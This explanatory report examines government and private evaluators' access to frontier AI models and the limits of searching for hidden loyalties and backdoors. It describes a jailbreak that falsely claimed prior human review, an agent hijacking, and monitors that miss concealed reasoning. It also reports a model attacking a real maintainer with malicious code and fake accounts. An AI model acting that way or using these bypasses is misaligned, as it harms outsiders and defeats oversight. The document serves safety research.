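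OpenAI described much less access for CAISI, the American centre. CAISI received ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, before release and used this early access to study the system's architecture. It then attacked the released version. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and could then take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI could do this with little more than the finished product because it knew what a successful attack would look like. It had also spent over a year testing OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, but OpenAI did not describe the access for those tests.

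Anthropic's account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), is mainly about its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. CAISI and AISI each evaluated several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. They also received helpful-only variants, details of the safeguards' architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and the detailed content policy.

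Anthropic also gave the government testers direct access to classifier scores. Such a classifier typically scores each message and blocks those that score above a threshold. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a message got through, while a tester who sees the score knows how close a failed attempt came and can adjust the wording step by step. The testers found that they could get content past an early classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed it. Another of their attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

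Classifier scores, like token probabilities, give evaluators a number instead of a single visible outcome. But the scores describe the filter rather than the model, and a filter trained to spot questions about weapons doesn't measure whether Claude favors one company's product over another's.

Neither company said that the institutes had fine-tuned a model, read its activations or held its weights. Anthropic mostly referred to "government red-teamers", so readers can't tell whether CAISI and AISI received the same things.

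AISI confirmed the outline in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, writing that both companies had given it "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of safeguards. The US confirmation, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), referred readers to the companies' posts and added nothing about access.

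### AISI's sabotage tests

AISI's alignment tests examine what a model chooses to do, so they are closer to a search for loyalties. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. It had published the Claude results in November 2025, in *Investigating models for misalignment*.

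The researchers used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model tests another. The evaluator model plays the user and invents the results of any commands the tested model runs. If the tested model refuses or becomes suspicious, the evaluator model can go back and try a different approach. In AISI's scenarios, the tested model had to help monitor or change the behaviour of an AI model, sometimes itself. It might object to some of these tasks, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself.

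An automated grader flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused the work, but did so openly.

AISI could read the full chain of thought of the three Claude models but not of GPT-5. The researchers counted how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and the Opus 4.5 snapshot in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did so in the text AISI could see, but it might have in its hidden reasoning, so its result can't be compared with the other two.

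Some of AISI's access can only be inferred from its methods. AISI based several scenarios on its experience with an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5, so Anthropic had apparently shared more than one version before release. AISI also needed a realistic imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It worked out the product's tools by inspecting the requests Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers, and it took examples of real use from its own staff's sessions. Anthropic had probably not supplied the tool details or usage examples, although Souly and colleagues do not say whether AISI asked for them.

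Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of getting away with it, or after some trigger that they did not test. A model with a narrow hidden loyalty would behave this way. In the test scenarios, sabotage would also mostly have protected the model's own values, and no outside person or group stood to benefit, so a model secretly loyal to a politician could have passed every test.

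### The investigation of Mythos 5

By autumn 2026, for Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI had the full chain of thought of eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI was now sharing the kind of reasoning that AISI had lacked for GPT-5.

AISI also ran all eight models with their cyber classifiers switched off. Switching off classifiers normally leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it suits a search for hidden loyalties better than using a helpful-only variant does.

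The investigation followed an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real person during one of AISI's hacking tests. The person maintained a software project unconnected with the test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. In its reasoning, it described the people it targeted as simulated.

The researchers recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on, inserting as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. Even after the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in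 3 of 25 samples. Mythos 5's answers did not predict its actions, which gives evaluators reason to worry about relying on questions to find a loyalty.

AISI then ran the eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 may be smaller than it looks, because the newer Claude models showed suspicion of being in an alignment test much more often. AISI couldn't tell whether they had become better behaved or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its output described the results of its commands as fabricated.

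Access to activations might have helped with this problem. Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, included measuring awareness of evaluation that the model had not put into words and inhibiting the internal representations behind that awareness, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). A tester who can inhibit these representations can check whether a model still behaves well when it is less aware of the test. AISI relied heavily on chains of thought and answers to questions. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, both come from the model under investigation and are hard to verify.

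AISI also lacked information about how the models were trained. It suspected that training had favoured finishing the task over other considerations, but its evidence was indirect. The Star had reported in May that the institute's researchers do not learn how top models are made.

Anthropic could examine its own training but found no single root cause for the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 had shown in a similar incident at the company. It found that such reasoning had become less common across its released models, and suspected that newer training environments were the reason. It also acknowledged that its audit before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. So a developer with complete access can miss a serious problem and struggle to explain it, even when nobody has tried to hide it.

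Mythos 5.1 was among the eight models, although Anthropic had withheld it from AISI before launch, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Once AISI received the model, it could read the full reasoning and switch off the classifiers, as with the other seven.

### Mythos, Fable, GPT-5.6 and Gemini

In a short summary of external testing in the Mythos Preview system card, from April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "provided the model" to outside groups, including government organisations. They tested it for risks related to hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic refers separately to snapshots from different points in training and to a helpful-only version without any safeguards, but it doesn't specify in the summary which of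 these the governments had. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published findings six days after Anthropic's announcement.

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, days before the US government forced it offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer gave no details of the access. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5 and offered it only to trusted partners. If the two share weights, as this description suggests, testing Mythos 5 also tests the model that Fable's users get.

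OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes two AISI evaluations, one on alignment and one on monitorability, meaning how easily an overseer can catch misbehaviour. The trade publication Forkast reported some of AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw only the model's actions were significantly less reliable than monitors that read its reasoning. In 76% of cases where the model carried on with an act of sabotage, it thought about the sabotage in its chain of thought but did not disclose it. An evaluator without the raw reasoning would miss much of this evidence. Reading the reasoning may be less effective for finding hidden loyalties, however, because whoever planted one could also train the model not to write about it.

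Much less is public about Gemini. The Star reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Gemini, but the article did not name the versions or describe the access. AISI has also attacked the monitors that AI companies run internally, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Its brief notices of this work do not mention what the companies provided.

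### What private evaluators receive

Private organisations test many of the same models. METR, for example, measures the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave such groups early checkpoints and some of its own test results for evaluations of models including GPT-5. Organisations working on cybersecurity and biology tested models with and without safety mitigations. Several others, which OpenAI did not name, could read the chain of thought directly to look for scheming or deliberate underperformance. If this included GPT-5's reasoning, as the context suggests, some private testers had deeper access to that model than AISI had for its sabotage study.

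OpenAI also gave some evaluators "zero-data retention" where they needed it, meaning that it would not store their queries. This would help keep a search for hidden loyalties private from the developer. Holding the weights would be more secure, because under zero-data retention the queries still pass through the developer's servers and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to store them.

OpenAI was more restrictive about fine-tuning. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with public weights, it tested whether an attacker could retrain the model into something highly dangerous. OpenAI's own staff did the retraining. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations. It explained that worst-case experiments on this scale need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. That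 argument is reasonable for such experiments but less convincing for smaller fine-tuning jobs, since researchers have undone a model's safety training with only a few examples.

Private evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements in return for access, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It has approved METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1, among others. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself. A private tester may therefore need permission even to describe its access. OpenAI did not say whether its agreements with the two governments contain similar terms.

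AISI, a government body, is also giving METR the transcripts of the Mythos 5 incident, along with "relevant access", for an independent review.

### The published tests compared

| Model | Date | Evaluator | Access reported | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | November 2024 | AISI and CAISI | Before release; depth not stated | General evaluation | UK AISI |
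| o1 | December 2024 | AISI and CAISI | Before release; depth not stated | General evaluation | UK AISI |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 2025 | CAISI and AISI | Unprotected, helpful-only and guarded versions; classifier scores; safeguard documents | Safeguards | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | CAISI | Early access, then the released product | Product security | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | May to August 2025 | AISI | Helpful-only variants; safeguard prototypes; policy guidance; monitors' chain of thought; some mitigations off | Biological safeguards | OpenAI |
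| GPT-5 and other OpenAI models | By November 2025 | Private evaluators | Early checkpoints; for some, fewer mitigations or chain of thought | Capabilities and scheming | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 snapshot | November 2025 | AISI | Full chain of thought | Sabotage | Souly and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Published April 2026 | AISI | Queries without full chain of thought | Sabotage | Souly and colleagues |
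| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Government organisations | "The model" | Four risk areas | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | AISI | Not stated | Cyber capabilities | UK AISI |
| Gemini, version not given | By May 2026 | AISI | Not stated | Safety testing | The Star |
| Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | June 2026 | CAISI | Not stated | Not stated | Transformer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | AISI | Chain of thought | Alignment and monitorability | Forkast |
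| Eight models, including Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | AISI | Full chain of thought; cyber classifiers off | Unsanctioned attacks | Järviniemi and colleagues |

The table's sources don't report any government body fine-tuning one of these models, reading its activations or holding its weights. The deepest access on record was AISI's access to raw reasoning and to models with their safeguards removed. Charnock and colleagues class both as black-box access.

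This is weak evidence that such access never happened. Much of the detail comes from developers, who chose what to publish and had no reason to disclose requests they had refused. The Star reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. AISI also had a research programme on "white box control" by July 2025, so it has staff who know how to work with a model's internals, though its notice of the programme doesn't name the models. If AISI had read a closed model's activations in confidence, none of these documents would have had to mention it.

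### CAISI's silence

Even less is public about CAISI's access, partly because the government has restricted what the centre can publish. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly ordered it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Later that month US senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the block and explain why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements from public view. Transformer had reported that a section of the department's website on the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft disappeared in May without explanation.

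The halt was partial. NIST's page for the centre still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June, and in July CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Anyone can download the weights of both models, so the two assessments are not evidence about access to American models. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

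Transformer also noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have had less access, found less, or reported its findings privately.

CAISI is also small. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. By Transformer's count, AISI has more than three times as many staff. CAISI has some well-known experts, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. But fine-tuning and research on activations require specialists and computing power, so the budget could limit what CAISI does with a model even if a company offered full access.

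The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

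A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

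## Cases in which a government body held the weights

No public account of CAISI's or AISI's tests on closed American models reports that either body held the weights. Governments have held weights in other circumstances, and those cases help show how useful possession is in a search for hidden loyalties. Possession here means having a copy of the weights on machines the government body controls. It doesn't necessarily include permission to open that copy, retrain it and read its activations, because the licence or contract under which a laboratory runs a model might forbid inspecting it. A body with both possession and permission might still not search the model for a loyalty. For example, an agency might be free to inspect a model but only give it exam questions.

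### Chinese models that anyone can download

The clearest cases involve Chinese models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of their leading models, so CAISI can obtain them without an agreement. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, counts five CAISI reports on such models since January 2025.

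*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is CAISI's fullest account of how it ran a model whose weights it held. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check its set-up. It did not query Z.ai's own service, and it warns that tests of that service might give different results. A company could publish one set of weights and run another for its customers, so finding no hidden loyalty in the downloaded weights would not show that the service has none.

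CAISI also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, on rented or owned cloud processors, for an evaluation published in May (CAISI, 2026). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI also used locally run weights to assess three older DeepSeek models in 2025.

It is less clear whether a government body held the weights of Moonshot's models. CAISI's short December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't describe how the centre ran the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The two institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They may well have queried the model on somebody else's servers. According to Just Security, this was AISI's first standalone assessment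 of a Chinese model, but that is not evidence that AISI held the weights.

Permission is rarely a problem with open weights. Just Security points out that users can inspect and fine-tune these models and run them entirely on American hardware. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement only from companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year, so this condition would not stop a government evaluator from studying its own copy.

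### What CAISI did with the weights

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. In every test, staff gave the model text or tasks and scored its output. They left its built-in refusals in place and did not test any "abliterated" version, meaning one altered to stop it refusing. CAISI acknowledges in its report that the safeguard results are therefore only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

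Altering the weights would not have been expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), estimated that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing could strip the safeguards from a newer Z.ai model. CAISI had a reason to leave GLM-5.2 intact, since it wanted to measure the model as people would deploy it. But although CAISI was free to examine the model however it liked, it published only results that it could have obtained with black-box access.

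According to the same document, CAISI queried American models through cloud services for comparison. For the capability tests, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outside filters switched off and the trained refusals still active. So although CAISI had the Chinese model's weights, it examined that model in much the same way as the American models, which it could test without their weights.

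In the hijacking tests, CAISI put each model to work in a simulated office and hid an attacker's instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. In the 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model had been 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Hijacking and planted loyalties can both make a model serve somebody other than its user, but a hijacker relies on text that the model reads, while a planted loyalty is already in the weights and needs no such message. A model could therefore resist every hijacker and still serve a hidden principal, who would have good reason to want it to resist other people's attacks.

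CAISI's other 2026 reports were narrower. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and compared the model's costs with those of an American model. With AISI, it tested whether Kimi K3 could write software exploits and break into a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack.

CAISI has a mandate to assess the risk of backdoors in adversaries' systems, but its announced findings on the 2025 DeepSeek models and its four later reports include no examination of activations and no search for a backdoor.

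The centre may have done work that it did not publish. It tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release in January 2025, according to a first-hand account in Just Security, and the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The House committees' report has a classified annex, and the committees also received classified briefings. A secret search of a Chinese model is therefore possible, but no public source describes one.

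### Open bias and concealed allegiance

CAISI did look for one form of partiality in its DeepSeek evaluation, by measuring how often models' answers agreed with misleading CCP talking points. The evaluation included 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic reported that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

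For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used a larger set of questions and reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warned against comparing these scores with the earlier ones because it had changed the questions.

CAISI's published results don't support Just Security's claim that CAISI has found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Chinese. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but it was less censored in English. CAISI's three reports on later models give no alignment scores.

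Running the weights locally made the DeepSeek result easier to interpret. If CAISI had used DeepSeek's website, a filter on the company's servers might have produced the censorship. With the model running on other machines, the censorship had to come from the model itself. CAISI still scored the model only on its answers.

Finding a concealed allegiance would require a different test, because somebody who wanted a model to serve the Chinese Communist Party covertly would probably train it to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre neutrally. Denying the massacre would reveal the model's bias to anyone who asked. A low alignment score therefore would not rule out a secret loyalty, and a high score would not establish one, since censored training text or compliance with Chinese censorship rules could produce the same answers.

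CAISI's test also assumes that any hidden loyalty is to the CCP. It would probably miss a loyalty to a company, or to an engineer who had tampered with the training data. And it measures a model's answers about politics, but a disloyal model could do more damage in work with no obvious political content, such as programming.

In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike published a study of DeepSeek models. According to a summary by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the models tended to write flawed code when prompts mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minorities. For DeepSeek-R1, such references raised the likelihood of severe security flaws by as much as half, according to Just Security. A test that asks only for opinions would not reveal this behaviour.

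The other finding is closer to a loyalty test because it comes from varying who would benefit. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026, SecurityWeek) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. The code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor.

An effect of that size would be easy to miss. If a fifth of the model's programs were hackable anyway, and the 19% is a relative increase, the share for the American contractor would be just under 24%. A tester would need about 1,850 programs for each customer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would test only one pair of customers, which the tester would already have to have thought to compare.

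Neither finding proves that anyone planted a loyalty, because a model whose training discourages certain subjects might do worse work when they come up. Both discoveries were possible without reading a model's internals. Holding the weights would be more useful for follow-up, such as checking whether the contractor's name changes the model's activations before it writes any code.

American officials have warned about such behaviour in general terms. NSA guidance lists hidden backdoors among the dangers of models that organisations get from others, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee found that Chinese models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

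Just Security proposes that NIST write testing standards that cover backdoors. It describes the presence of backdoors as measurable, along with ideological alignment and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Calling backdoors measurable is optimistic, because a tester can count successful jailbreaks but has no way to count triggers that nobody has found.

### The weights at Los Alamos

The best-documented case of a closed American model's weights being held at a government site is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the lab for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the American nuclear stockpile.

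In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers there would share it with researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

That May, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security delivered the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026). In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3.

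These accounts establish that the laboratory physically held the weights. Its computers have no connection to the wider internet, so the model had to run on the laboratory's own hardware. But neither account states who controls the weights. OpenAI's or Microsoft's staff might administer the software, and OpenAI might have the right to take the weights back.

It is also unclear from the public accounts whether the laboratory may inspect the model. A computer's administrators can usually read the files on it, but a contract could forbid this, and encryption could make it difficult if the weights can be decrypted only inside protected hardware. The locked cases and armed guards suggest that OpenAI was worried about theft, so it probably restricted copying, but it could still have allowed researchers to read activations.

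There is no report that anyone at Los Alamos searched o3 for a hidden loyalty. The laboratory listed scientific uses for the model, including studying how plutonium ages and making sure that guardrails against biological threats work. Vox reported that staff use it from their desktops much as the public uses ChatGPT. Los Alamos had worked with OpenAI on safety before, including on an assessment of o1's reasoning abilities, but the laboratory described that work in January 2025, months before it received the weights.

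A closed network only partly protects against a disloyal model. It makes it much harder for the model to send secrets out, and it prevents the developer from changing the model remotely. But a loyalty already in the weights when they were delivered could still skew an analysis or introduce a flaw into a simulation. If the loyalty activated only during classified weapons work, outside evaluators might never trigger it. Los Alamos staff could test the model on that work, so they would be unusually well placed to search for a hidden loyalty if their agreement with OpenAI allowed it.

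Much less is public about comparable installations by other developers. Vox describes extensive cooperation between AI companies and the nuclear weapons complex, but no other delivery of weights. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow for classified testing, but a developer can provide that through a cleared cloud. Nextgov/FCW's report on the agreements does not mention weights.

### The nuclear agency's tests of Claude

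The NNSA has also tested Anthropic's models, in a partnership that began in April 2024. Its staff spent a year red-teaming Claude (attacking it to find weaknesses) in what Anthropic called "a secure environment", to find out whether the model could give users dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons.

Anthropic did not explain whose computers Claude ran on, what the secure environment consisted of or whether the agency held the weights. Its account clearly implies only that the agency could query the model. The use of a secure environment is not evidence of deeper access, because an expert's questions about bomb design may themselves reveal secrets and would need protection even if the agency could only query the model.

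After the red-teaming, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, written at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that distinguishes worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The two sides tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, because the agency could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. In these tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. In real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East.

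Anthropic reported no inspection of the model's internals by the agency and no search for hidden loyalties.

In the table, "none published" and "none reported" leave open the possibility of secret work.

| Case | Possession of the weights | Permission to inspect | Search for hidden loyalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, CAISI, 2025 | Yes, according to TechRepublic | Yes, open weights | None published; CAISI measured open bias |
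| Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI, 2025 | Available to download; hosting not stated | Yes, open weights | None published; CAISI measured open bias |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI, 2026 | Yes | Yes, open weights | None published |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI, 2026 | Yes | Yes, open weights | None published |
| Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI, 2026 | Not stated; report preceded the planned release | Yes, once Moonshot released the weights | None published |
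| OpenAI's o3, Los Alamos, 2025 | On the laboratory's computer; control not stated | Not stated | None reported |
| Claude, NNSA, from 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | None reported |

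## What mathematics says about finding a hidden behaviour

No public source describes a government search for a hidden loyalty, but before running any tests, an evaluator can work out part of the effort a search would take. The simplest case is a tester with black-box access who sends prompts at random.

### Sampling at random

Suppose a behaviour appears on a fraction p of the inputs that a tester might send. One random test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

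1 − (1 − p)^n

If a hidden behaviour appears on one input in a million, 100,000 tests have about a 9.5% chance of finding it. A 95% chance takes about three million tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that a tester needs about ln(1/η)/p tests to keep the chance of a miss below η, where p is the fraction of inputs on which the behaviour appears. For a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 inputs, that means 2,996 tests for 95% confidence and 4,606 for 99%.

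A run of 100,000 clean tests is evidence that a behaviour is rare, because if it appeared on more than about 3 inputs in 100,000, the tester would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing it. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models in use process billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour would appear 1,000 times daily.

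These figures are reliable only if the tests resemble real use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers rarely tested it in snow but whose owner lives somewhere snowy. An attacker can create the same mismatch on purpose and make it far larger. If the hidden behaviour is triggered by five words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, there are 10^20 possible sequences, and a tester who tried a trillion different ones would have a one-in-100-million chance of hitting the right one. The attacker knows the phrase and can use it at any time.

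Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not necessarily help. Srivastava proves that when the triggers follow no pattern a tester could exploit, m questions have at most an m × p chance of hitting one, however the tester chooses them. For an evaluator who can read the model's internals, the limit instead depends on how accurately a detector recognises the hidden state.

Researchers can estimate rare behaviours from far fewer tests, but their methods rely on warning signs that a planted trigger may not give. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad answer, even when that likelihood was tiny, and extrapolated from the highest likelihoods. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from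 the same distribution, and an attacker would break that assumption.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores each answer for severity, keeps the prompts that produced the worst ones, searches near those and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, six rounds reach a one-in-a-million event. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave extremely long answers. Length comes in degrees, so the search can move gradually towards longer answers. But if a hidden behaviour needs five trigger words, a prompt with four of them might get an ordinary answer, and its score would not show that the prompt was close.

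Unlike a password, a hidden loyalty can respond to near matches. Lamerton and Roger trained one version of their model without any examples of how it should treat other politicians, and it also acted for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 test conversations, mostly for figures who resembled the right one. An evaluator could use such mistakes as clues to the loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger added the missing examples, the mistakes fell to one conversation in 100 or fewer.

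### The cost of a guided search

An evaluator looking for a loyalty can do better than random prompts by listing possible principals and activation conditions, then testing every pair. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 audits per pair with Petri, the automated tool that AISI used in its sabotage tests. With 1,000 principals and 1,000 conditions, that comes to 20 million audits. If each audit cost a dollar, testing one version of one model would cost $20 million. Lamerton and Roger call such a search "computationally prohibitive" even for a moderately broad set of possibilities.

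A good guess about the principal reduces the cost more than any likely fall in the price of an audit:

| What the evaluator has | Principals | Conditions | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long lists | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000,000 |
| A shortlist of principals | 10 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| The right principal | 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| The right principal and a shortlist of conditions | 1 | 20 | 400 |

The guess could come from records of who could alter the training data, or from asking who would gain most from controlling this model. Lamerton and Roger also suggest grouping conditions with similar meanings, so that one test can cover a whole group.

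All these totals assume that the right pair is on the list and that 20 audits are enough to reveal it. If the loyalty appeared in only 3% of audits of the right pair, 20 audits would have a 46% chance of catching it. The evaluator also needs comparison runs, because a model that nobody has tampered with sometimes gives loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts. Running every audit on a clean model too would double the totals. The evaluator would also have to investigate every false alarm, and a test that wrongly flags one innocent pair in 1,000 would flag about 1,000 of the million pairs.

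### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A guided search works only if the evaluator can think of an input that sets the behaviour off. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can sometimes make such an input practically impossible to find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change to the application.

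A backdoor is undetectable in the technical sense if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The guarantee has a black-box form and a white-box form, depending on the auditor's access to the model.

The black-box theorem covers classifiers from any training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Under it, an auditor without the key cannot find even one input on which the tampered and original models differ, because making such an input would be as hard as forging a digital signature.

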